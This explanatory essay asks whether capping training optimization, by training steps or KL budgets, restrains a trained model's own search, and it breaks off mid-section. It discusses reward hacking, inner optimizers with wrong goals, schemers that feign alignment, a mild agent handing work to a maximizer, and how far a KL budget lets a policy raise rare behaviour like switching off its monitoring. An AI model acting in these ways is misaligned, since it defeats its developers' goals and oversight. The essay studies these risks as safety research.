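# Does limiting optimization during training limit how hard the trained AI system optimizes?

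## Two places where optimization happens: in training and in the trained system

Optimization is a search through options for ones that score well on some criterion. In modern AI it can happen in two places. A training process searches over the weights of a neural network (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the network computes) for values that make the network good at a task. The finished network may then run its own search, for example over chess moves, routes, or draft answers to a question. Developers can control the training process directly, for example by stopping it after a few steps or by penalizing the network for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. It is much less clear whether such controls restrain the finished network's search. This matters for safety because a system that pursues its own goal to an extreme can cause harm that its developers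 did not want or train for.

### From training to a policy

Outer training adjusts a network's weights to improve its score on a training objective, usually by gradient descent. A program computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the score changes with each weight, and then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that improves the score. Each such move is called a gradient step, and a training run consists of many of them.

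Language models go through several rounds of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later rounds, shows how unrefined a model is after pretraining. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later rounds, answered the same prompt with two sentences about Bush and stopped.

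Those later rounds are called fine-tuning, which is further training that starts from the pretrained weights. Some fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and some uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring function rates them, and gradient steps make the highly rated answers more probable. The score may come from a reward model, a separate network trained on human comparisons between answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

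In reinforcement learning, the trained system is called a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. One of Lambert's examples is a thermostat that turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and probability 0 otherwise. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token or, more coarsely, the whole reply. The base policy is the earlier model, usually pretrained or instruction-tuned, that developers compare with the new policy to measure how far reinforcement learning has moved it.

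After training ends, the weights stay fixed, but the system can still search, plan or learn as it runs, which is run-time optimization. A chess program's code does not change during a game, yet the program works through an enormous number of positions before each move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He wrote that its programmers optimized once, when they built it, while the machine had to optimize every game separately.

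Language models may also optimize at run time. They can write out long reasoning before they answer, or produce many answers in parallel and return the most common one. Both methods use test-time compute, meaning computation done on the problem at hand rather than in training. According to Lambert, heavy reinforcement learning often leads models to generate more tokens per response, and the extra length correlates strongly with better results. A common form of training therefore tends to increase the computation available at run time, though longer output does not prove that a model is searching, since the extra text may just be rambling.

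### Inner optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for trained networks that search. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves.

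A bottle cap is an example of something that was optimized but does not itself optimize. It keeps water in a bottle very reliably, and one could describe it as maximizing the amount of water inside, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues, who use this example, put the ordinary image classifier in the same class. A network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the plan with the best predicted outcome is different, because gradient descent optimized it and it also optimizes. They call the training process the base optimizer and this sort of network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that others had proposed as the opposite of "meta". A plainer name is "inner optimizer". Its inner objective (their "mesa-objective") is the criterion it uses to choose.

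Hubinger and colleagues give compression as one reason training could produce a searcher even when nobody asked for one. Suppose the task is to output a path through a single long, complicated maze. A network could store the path as a list of turns, but the list would be long. A procedure that solves any maze (follow a corridor, back up at a dead end, try the next one) takes only a few lines to state. If outer training favours short descriptions, it may therefore settle on the general solver, even though the training environment contained only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost any training method to have some bias towards simplicity, but they say it is less clear how far realistic methods would select for inner optimizers.

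This process doesn't guarantee that the inner objective matches the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in training mazes where every door is red. An agent trying to reach a door and an agent trying to reach something red would earn the same reward there. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, the agent trying to reach something red would navigate to the furniture as skillfully as it reached doors in training.

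Under the structural definition, it is difficult to establish whether a given model is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the term has no general and precise definition and that the internals of networks are hard to interpret. They also leave open whether internal search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to pursue a coherent goal. Goal-directed behaviour alone is therefore only suggestive evidence of an inner optimizer.

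### Proxies, and why pushing on them goes wrong

Developers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they train on a measurable proxy, such as a reward model's score in place of user satisfaction. At first, a higher proxy score usually goes with a better result. As training continues, the ways to raise the score by improving the result run out, and further gains come increasingly from errors in the proxy. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Lambert describes the typical curve, on which true quality improves for a while and then declines as the proxy score keeps climbing, and he mentions models that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favoured them. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch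 and colleagues (2026) show a training run in which a small language model solved school mathematics problems and a larger model with access to the correct answers judged its work. The small model still learned to exploit the judge, which is usually called reward hacking, and the true reward collapsed.

### Measuring how far training has gone

The commonest guard against reward hacking is a limit on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the new policy and the base policy. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

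$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that a base policy Q gives reply A with probability 0.9 and reply B with probability 0.1, and that after fine-tuning the new policy P gives each with probability 0.5. The KL divergence of P from Q is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. If the base policy had given B a probability of only 0.001, the divergence would be about 2.76 nats, and if it had given B no probability at all, the divergence would be infinite. The measure is therefore most sensitive to actions that the new policy favours and the base policy almost never takes. It is also not symmetric. Swapping P and Q in the original example gives 0.37 nats, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. Cohen, Bengio and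 colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret the divergence as the amount of evidence an observer should expect to gain, from watching the new policy act, that the new policy and not the base policy is choosing the actions.

A KL budget is an upper limit on this divergence. In practice, developers mostly use a penalty, training the policy to maximize the reward minus β times the divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. A penalty doesn't set a strict upper limit, but researchers use the term "budget" for both. Whether the limit applies per token or per episode makes a large difference. Cohen and colleagues note that for a model that writes token by token, the divergence over the whole sequence equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Even an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a reply of 2,000 tokens.

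Optimization power, a related but distinct measure, comes from Yudkowsky's essay. To calculate it, one ranks all possible outcomes by some preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome achieved, and counts how many times the full space must be halved to reach that share. Each halving is one bit, so an outcome in the best millionth of the space represents about 20 bits. The count needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this explicit as a default distribution, which is what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action. The same outcome can represent many bits against one baseline and few against another.

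The two measures agree in one simple case, where the base policy is the baseline and a new policy produces only the best thousandth of the replies the base policy would have written, in the same relative proportions. The new policy's KL divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, which equals about 10 bits of selection. This is roughly why researchers use KL divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place. Cohen and colleagues describe experiments in which Gao and colleagues used it this way and found that the true reward first rises and then falls as the divergence grows. Outside this simple case, the measures differ. For example, a policy that drifts at random accumulates KL divergence without getting better at anything.

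### Why developers cap training

Capping optimization during training should leave the policy fewer reward-model errors to exploit. A reward model learns from answers that an early version of the policy wrote, so its scores are most reliable near that policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, the policy trained under a KL penalty performed much better than the one trained without it, which had drifted far and hacked the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for limits. It calls a proxy unhackable if a policy change that raises the proxy score can never lower the true reward, and proves that no non-trivial proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies. It concludes that developers who optimize a reward must restrict the policies available or control the optimization itself.

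Ackermann and colleagues note that the KL penalty slows training and limits how much a policy can learn. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used the penalty in 2026. But many developers of reasoning models have dropped it, arguing that their training runs are longer and that checks on correctness are harder to exploit than reward models.

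The cap reflects a broader hope, which the AI alignment reference site Arbital discusses as mild optimization. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a mildly optimizing AI told to paint one car pink paints the car and stops, without covering galaxies with pink cars or working to become slightly more certain that the car is pink. Optimizing a flawed measure less hard makes it less likely to break, which is also the reasoning behind a KL budget. But mildness describes how the finished system acts, whereas a KL budget limits how developers train it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the safety properties of a training process may not carry over to an inner optimizer it produces. Under Arbital's proposal, the power of any optimizers that arise inside a system would count toward the system's limit.

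### Three meanings of "how hard"

Much confusion about caps comes from the phrase "how hard the policy optimizes", which can mean at least three things. The first is departure from the base policy, which is how much the system's choices differ from the base policy's, measured in nats. The second is run-time search, which is how many options the system generates and compares before it acts, and how much computation it spends on them. The third is extremity on the inner objective, which is how close the chosen outcome is to the top of the system's own ranking. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay draws part of this distinction by separating power, which shows in outcomes, from effort, which depends on the search procedure.

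A KL budget by definition limits how far the trained policy can move from the base policy. It doesn't necessarily limit run-time search, because KL divergence compares the probabilities of actions, not the computation that produced them. Suppose one network solves the single maze with a stored list of turns and another uses a general solver. Both output the same path on that maze, so the divergence between them is zero, even though only the second network searches. Similarly, if the base policy already searches, a budget of zero nats leaves all of that search in place. A large divergence also need not add any search, as when fine-tuning makes a model answer every question in Latin.

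The amount of search a system does also doesn't determine how extreme its choices or outcomes are. A chess program in a lost position can examine millions of lines and still lose. Arbital points out that at many steps in a system's reasoning, taking the top-ranked option would be just as easy as taking a random good one, so an extreme choice need not take extra effort. A modest target doesn't rule out extreme choices either. A system that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 may accept one with an expected score of 0.99999999.

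A KL budget limits departure from the base policy, but it restricts extreme outcomes only to the extent that the base policy makes the actions leading to them improbable. A cap on the number of gradient steps is even looser, because it limits only how many times training may change the weights, and that number alone doesn't determine any of the three quantities.

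## The argument that a mildly trained system can still optimize strongly

Stopping training early limits the training process. Whether it also limits the trained network's own search depends on how the work is divided between the two. Hubinger and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of this division. They built it to explain why training might produce inner optimizers, and did not apply it to limits on training. But the model includes a quantity for the amount of training, so lowering that quantity shows how the search changes in the model.

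### Tuning and search

The model is based on the hypothesis that performing at a given level in an environment takes some minimum amount of optimization power. Optimization has to halve the set of policies a network could follow enough times that only good ones remain. Outer training can do this in advance by tuning the network's learned responses to suit the task, or the network can do part of it at run time by searching for a good action in the case at hand.

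Whether it is easier for training to produce a set of rules or a search depends on the task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network can master it without learning to search. Chess and Go are harder to reduce to rules. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, the best programs for these games in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. They suspect that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would have to learn something like a tree search, and researchers have since found signs of learned planning in some game-playing networks.

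Search has the advantage in varied environments because it only has to solve the current case, whereas a tuned habit has to work in every situation that triggers it. Search also works immediately in situations that training never covered, while outer training can respond to them only afterwards, by changing the weights.

### The toy model

Suppose an environment has N instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. Let P be the optimization power of outer training, in bits. Hubinger and colleagues take P to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let x be the optimization power that the trained network applies to each instance at run time, and let f(x) be the training power needed to produce a network that can do that much search.

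Training then spends f(x) on building the search and has P − f(x) left for tuning. It has to spread the tuning over all N instances, so each receives (P − f(x))/N bits. The search runs afresh on every instance and contributes its full x bits each time. If training settles on the amount of search that gives each instance the most optimization in total, that amount is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]\quad\text{subject to } f(x)\le P$$

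Hubinger and colleagues conclude that search becomes more attractive as N grows, because the tuning is spread more thinly. The effect of lowering P takes one further step. A small increase in x adds that many bits of search to every instance and costs each instance f′(x) / N times as many bits of tuning. More search is therefore worth its cost as long as f′(x) is less than N. If each additional bit of search costs more than the one before, the best amount is the point where

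$$f'(x^*)=N$$

P no longer appears in this condition, so the best amount of search, x*, is the same for a long training run and a short one, provided that the short run includes at least f(x*), the training needed to produce that much search. If it doesn't, all of the training goes into search and none into tuning, and x is as large as P allows.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f. If, for illustration, f(x) = x² and N = 100, then f′(x) = 2x, so the best amount of search is 50 bits, which takes 2,500 bits of training power.

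| Training power P | Spent on building search | Tuning per instance | Search per instance | Total per instance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 975 | 50 | 1,025 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 900 | 900 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Cutting the training budget P from 100,000 to 10,000 removes 900 bits of tuning from each instance but doesn't change the search. The search shrinks only once P falls below 2,500, and it shrinks more slowly than P does. At P = 900, the network has 36% of the training budget it needs for the full search but still gets 60% of that search's bits.

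The cap makes the network much less capable overall, reducing the total from 1,025 bits to 125. But it also raises the share that comes from the network's own search, from about 5% in the first row to 40% in the second. That could matter for safety, because tuning shapes the network's actions directly by the training objective, whereas a search chooses them by the inner objective, which may be different.

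The number of instances affects when a cap starts to limit search. With the same f and N = 1,000, the best amount of search would be 500 bits, which requires a budget of 250,000. A budget of 100,000 would limit search to about 316 bits. So a cap is more likely to limit search when the training tasks are diverse, but the resulting search is still several times stronger than in the narrower environment.

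### How much the result depends on its assumptions

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The shape of f is an important one for the question of caps. Suppose that every bit of search takes the same amount of training, say 50 bits, with N still at 100. Search is then always the better use of training, so all of the training goes into it. A cap would therefore restrain the inner optimizer in proportion, and halving P would halve the search.

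Now suppose that the machinery for search has to be nearly complete before it helps. If building it takes 2,500 bits of training and it then supplies 50 bits at run time, 2,400 bits of training produce no search and 2,500 produce the full amount. Hubinger and colleagues give this some support by suggesting that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves. They also note that the network's computing power limits x. They don't estimate f for any real network, so a developer can't use the model to find the threshold.

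The model also assumes that training finds the best division between tuning and search. But gradient descent makes whatever small changes improve the score now, and a run that stops early may be far from the optimum. Elsewhere in their paper, Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a process tends to develop components with few dependencies before components with many. A search needs ways to propose options, predict their results and compare them, and none of these is much use alone. By that reasoning, tuning would develop first and search late, so stopping early could leave a network with plenty of tuning and no search, the opposite of what the table shows.

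Hubinger and colleagues apply the same argument to goals. Pursuing a simple proxy takes fewer components than pursuing the training objective itself, so they expect an inner optimizer to become competent at the proxy first and perhaps come closer to the training objective later. If they are right, a developer who stops training soon after search appears might be left with a system that searches capably but pursues the wrong goal.

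Most real tasks also overlap, which violates the assumption that instances have nothing in common. If the 100 instances fell into 10 families, each with a shared policy, N would effectively be 10, and the quadratic illustration would give only 5 bits of search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that N is somewhat vague, because one can divide the same environment into instances at several levels of detail.

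For language models, the toy model's most important omission is probably pretraining. The toy model starts from an untrained network, but developers usually apply KL budgets and short training runs to a network that has already had an enormous amount of training. Suppose pretraining has produced 50 bits of search. With N = 100, a further 100 bits of fine-tuning could add one bit of tuning per instance, and the 50 bits of search would still be there. One way to test whether pretraining produces this kind of run-time optimization is through in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

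Nothing in the toy model corresponds to a KL budget. P stands for an amount of training, while KL divergence measures how much two policies differ in behaviour, and a long training run can produce a policy that behaves much like the initial one. The toy model therefore applies directly to limits on training steps, but to KL budgets only through the point about pretraining.

### Other pressures for and against search

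The maze example showed that a preference for short descriptions favours search. Hubinger and colleagues identify several sources of this preference, including penalties on the weights, architectures that reuse the same weights in several places, and the limited size of the network. Getting the most performance out of a small network's fixed capacity favours compact procedures over long lists. A cap on training might also favour compact procedures. If a short run can write only a little information into the weights, a compact general method could be a better use of it than hundreds of special rules.

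But a compact method can still be hard to find. Gradient descent improves a network through small local changes, so it can reach a search algorithm, even a very good one, only if performance rises more or less steadily along the way. This favours caps on training, since a short run can't follow a long path. It favours them less in fine-tuning, because a pretrained model may already contain most of the algorithm's components, and the remaining path may be short.

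Developers could instead penalize the time that a network takes to compute its answer. This targets run-time search more directly than a cap on training does, because it encourages training to find useful heuristics in advance and leave less for the network to compute. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the penalty also has a drawback. If an inner optimizer does arise, the penalty makes it more likely to have a simple proxy as its goal, because pursuing a proxy takes less computation than working out at run time what serves the training objective. They give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can learn the same lesson with much less computation.

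The architecture also affects whether a network learns to search. A network that can store intermediate results has more room for complicated searches, and one with a hand-written search built in gains less from learning another. Hubinger and colleagues also observed in 2019 that developers used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which seemed to favour tuned heuristics over search. That reason is weaker now that many language models reason at length before they answer. The text they write also gives them a way to store intermediate results.

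### What evolution can show

In the best-known example of an outer optimizer producing an inner one, the outer optimizer is natural selection, which favours organisms that pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out fairly simple responses that selection has tuned in advance. In the terms of the toy model, selection has to spread its tuning over a huge range of situations, so each response stays simple. Animals with brains can work out some of their responses themselves, and humans can plan for situations that none of their ancestors encountered. Humans also use this ability for purposes other than reproduction, and Hubinger and colleagues give the examples of building computers and deciding not to have children.

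Evolution, a slow process with no foresight, produced humans, who can plan ahead and do so quickly. This doesn't prove that a weak process can create a strong optimizer, because evolution is weak only in the sense that each generation changes little. It had hundreds of millions of years to produce animals with brains, so it hardly resembles a short fine-tuning run. The example also can't show how much less evolution would have been enough to produce a system that plans.

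The comparison with evolution has other weaknesses. Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. This puts pressure on evolution to find compact designs, and they regard compactness as one reason for search to arise. Gradient descent sets a network's weights directly, so it lacks this source of pressure. Natural selection also doesn't correct a brain's decisions during its lifetime, while gradient descent keeps adjusting a network throughout training. Once training stops, though, a deployed network also acts without correction.

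Hubinger and colleagues offer the analogy as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares use evolution to support a stronger claim, that AI systems will develop alien preferences and kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes them for this and argues that their case is closer to an extended metaphor than to a testable theory.

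### When a mild agent chooses a strong tool

An agent could also decide to create a strong optimizer. An AI that follows Arbital's rule of accepting any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 might rewrite itself as a maximizer, or build a second AI that maximizes to do the job. This could take little effort, and the result would easily meet the threshold. Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI because that is easier than doing the work.

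Such an agent is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, which means it can approve of staying as it is but can equally approve of becoming something quite different. Arbital contrasts it with a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from, for example, the best 1% of outcomes and never tries to narrow them further. Handing the task to a maximizer would narrow them further, so according to Arbital, a quantilizer would not be indifferent to the change.

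This argument doesn't carry over directly to gradient descent, because gradient descent doesn't compare plans or choose tools. It won't produce a maximizer merely because a maximizer would be an easy way to get a good score. A strong inner optimizer can emerge only if a series of small improvements leads to it, and Arbital's argument gives no reason to think such a series exists.

The point about loose criteria does carry over. A rule such as "stop training when the score reaches 0.95" allows any network that reaches that score, whether by habit or by intensive search. Which kind training produces depends on the starting weights, the data and the biases of the training method.

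Arbital's argument applies in full to a finished system that makes plans and can start other programs. Suppose someone asks a language model for a reasonable delivery schedule, and the model writes one line of code that calls an exhaustive solver. The model has barely searched, but the schedule may be the best one possible. This is probably welcome for deliveries, but if the objective were flawed, the damage would depend on the power of the solver, which the limits on the model's training did not affect. The argument rests on reasoning about idealized agents, however, and according to Arbital, the problem would be hard to demonstrate in the machine learning of its day.

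### The view that training produces habits and not maximizers

The argument so far assumes that training is likely to produce a network that searches for the highest score on some inner objective. Some researchers think this is badly wrong. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes a network by making certain actions more likely in certain situations, rather than by giving it a goal to maximize.

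Turner imagines someone who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. While the AI is doing this, its computations are probably about trash and trash cans, so the reward strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Computations about the button play no part in the behaviour, so the reward doesn't strengthen them. If the AI later discovers what the button does, it still has no motive to press it. Its existing dispositions would even give it a reason not to, because pressing the button might change it so that it no longer puts trash away.

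On this view, training produces many dispositions that become active in different contexts. Such a system could plan without searching for the maximum of anything. A person choosing a restaurant may think of three, compare them and go to the best. The person does not search every possible evening for the one they would rate highest, including bizarre evenings that they would rate wrongly. A network that planned this way would do some run-time search but would seldom reach the extremes of its own ranking. If most trained networks are like this, there is much less for a cap on training to prevent.

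Turner also replies to the objection that training selects for agents that obtain a lot of reward. He notes that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimize for it, so selecting for a quantity does not guarantee that the result will optimize for that quantity. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the goal, or reaching a red object if the goal is always red.

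Hubinger and colleagues use nearly the same examples, and both sides expect the inner objective to differ from the training objective. Turner's essay is mainly about what a trained system pursues and less about how hard the system pursues it, and Turner describes agents that "intelligently optimize" for putting trash away. An AI that searched relentlessly for new ways to get trash into cans would be consistent with Turner's main claim.

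The claim is also limited in scope. Turner added in 2023 that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions without learning a model of the world to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. Systems like AlphaZero, the game-playing program that searches for moves with the best predicted result, are the natural counterexample. Turner acknowledges that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. This gap matters because such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and how to maximize them.

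The restaurant example also has a weakness, because a short list of options limits the search only if the process that produced the list was not very selective. If a network proposes three plans and all of them come from the best thousandth of the plans available, it has applied about 10 bits of selection before comparing them. A small number of visible alternatives is therefore poor evidence of mild optimization.

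### Counting arguments and the hospital planner

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to a different step, the claim that training will probably produce schemers. Schemers are AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. One argument for this claim is that a schemer can have almost any goal, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific one, so there are more ways to end up with a schemer.

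Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers elsewhere, yet trained networks generalize to new sums. They also cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These networks often had weights close to those of the normally trained network. That network scored 98.5% on new data, so training evidently does not pick at random from the networks that fit the training data.

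The objection doesn't undermine the toy model, which predicts search because search performs better, not because there are more ways to build it. It could undermine Hubinger and colleagues' claim about goals, which is a counting argument. They argue that when many objectives are indistinguishable in the training environment, most inner optimizers that perform well will have the wrong one.

Several people defended such arguments in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. Evan Hubinger, first author on the 2019 paper, replied that one should count the programs or weight settings that produce a function, not the functions themselves. A simple function leaves many details free to vary, so far more settings produce it than produce a complex one, and this count correctly predicts that networks generalize. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, added that counting and simplicity arguments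 are two forms of the same argument. A sufficiently capable schemer would also give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so success in training would reveal little about the goal.

Another commenter raised an experiment that gives some support to each side. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Training did produce the wrong goal, but placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected it. Someone who simply counted the possible goals would not have expected such a small change to be enough.

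*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) explains why the dispute is hard to settle. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one draws the chord at random. Similarly, a count of possible goals depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In the discussion that followed, the author observed that very few of the DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. The author still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems.

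Belrose and Pope also doubt that inner goals would matter much even if they existed. They expect few networks to have a separate slot for a goal that a general-purpose search then serves, because keeping a search ready for every possible goal is inefficient and specialized methods do better on a known task. They prefer to treat talk of goals as a summary of behaviour. Their example of a system that does have an explicit objective is a hospital planner. It asks a language model for N possible plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier that estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They think raising N would lead the planner to plans that fool the classifier, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never to operate, and would not make it hack its server or blackmail the hospital's administrator.

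This has some force as an argument against scheming, because a search can only find what its candidates and scoring function allow, and a classifier trained on old medical plans has no particular tendency to favour elaborate plots. But a hospital that stops operating is also a serious failure. It happens because the planner pushes a flawed measure to its extreme, which mild optimization is supposed to prevent. A cap on training would do little to stop this, because the operator can change N afterwards. Raising N from a thousand to a million increases the selection from about 10 bits to about 20 without any further training.

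## What a KL budget guarantees and what it leaves open

Unlike a cap on training steps, a KL budget gives developers a guarantee if three conditions hold. The budget must cover a whole episode, such as a full conversation or an agent's complete attempt at a task. The base policy must be safe, and the trained policy must stay within the budget in every situation it encounters.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

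Let π₀ be the base policy, R(y) the reward for a complete output y, and β the weight of the KL penalty. Exactly one policy π maximizes the average reward minus the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy, π*, is the best because the training objective equals β ln Z − β D_KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

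Suppose the base policy gives reply A a probability of 0.9 and reply B a probability of 0.1, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 1, the best policy gives B a probability of 23%. With β = 0.5 this rises to 45%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the base policy as a prior belief about what to write, the reward as evidence, and π* as the updated belief. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy would give all its probability to the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty preserves the original model's fluency and variety. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for π* over an agent's whole trajectory, so the formula also covers systems that take many steps.

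The formula gives zero probability to any output that the base policy could not produce. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) adds that two equally rewarded outputs keep the ratio they had under the base policy. If 99% of the outputs that earn a certain reward come from habit and 1% from search, the optimal policy keeps that split. Search becomes more common relative to habit only if its outputs earn more reward. This holds for the optimal policy's outputs, but not necessarily for the computation that produces them.

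In some cases the budget also limits how extreme the results can be. If the scores of the base policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of the base policy can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K), which is 4.5 standard deviations for 10 nats and 8.9 for 40. Korbak and colleagues mention experiments in which reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, though they say the Bayesian account does not yet explain why. The limit holds for any score that is normally distributed under the base policy, including one that measures an inner objective the developers don't know about. This is the strongest argument for KL budgets as a restraint on inner optimizers, but it depends on the normal distribution, and the scores of a base policy that very occasionally does something drastic aren't normally distributed.

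### How far a budget can raise a rare behaviour

Let p be the probability that the base policy shows some behaviour during an episode, such as trying to switch off its monitoring, and let p′ be the probability under the new policy. Sorting episodes into those with the behaviour and those without it can only reduce the measured divergence, so a policy with a budget of K nats must satisfy

$$p'\ln\frac{p'}{p}+(1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\le K$$

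The terms p′ ln p′ and (1 − p′) ln(1 − p′) together are never below −ln 2, and the term containing ln(1 − p) never lowers the total. What remains is p′ ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

$$p'\le\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

This bound needs no assumption about the reward or the training method. The table shows the highest new probability it allows.

| Base probability p | With 1 nat | With 10 nats | With 20 nats | Nats needed for certainty |
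| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 18% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8% | 52% | 99.9% | 20.7 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 4% | 23% | 45% | 46.1 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 2% | 12% | 22% | 92.1 |

The protection is weak because it depends on the logarithm of p. If the base policy does something once in a billion episodes, a 10-nat budget still lets the new policy do it in about half of its episodes. A policy that showed the behaviour in 51% of episodes and otherwise acted like the base policy would stay within the budget, so the weakness doesn't come from a loose bound. Whether training produces such a policy depends on how much reward the behaviour earns.

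Jessica Taylor's quantilizer gives much stronger protection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor was a research fellow, announced it in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer samples from the top-scoring fraction q of a base policy's distribution and keeps the relative probabilities of the actions in that fraction. Each of those actions becomes 1/q times as probable and all others drop to zero, so no behaviour can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was.

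The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/q). A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to q = 1/22,026, which means a behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution can rise to at most about one in 45,000. Under a KL budget of 10 nats, the same behaviour can rise to 52%. The quantilizer limits the increase for every action separately, whereas a KL budget limits an average, so a policy can use the whole budget on one rare behaviour. Choosing the best of n drafts also limits the increase for each behaviour separately, because the chance that any of the n drafts shows a behaviour is at most n times the chance for one draft.

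A fixed penalty can protect almost as well as a quantilizer if the reward is bounded. If the total reward for an episode always lies between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of any behaviour by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes. If the only way to earn more reward is very rare, this adjustment can keep lowering β until the rare behaviour is frequent enough for the divergence to reach the target. Rewards that accumulate over a long episode also widen the range of possible totals, which weakens the protection even when β stays fixed.

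### The price of a strong optimizer

Suppose the base policy acts as a capable planner with its own goal in a fraction p of its episodes. A new policy could act this way every time by producing only those episodes, in the same relative proportions. Each of them would become 1/p times as probable, so the new policy's KL divergence from the base policy would be ln(1/p), or about 9.2 nats for p = 10⁻⁴.

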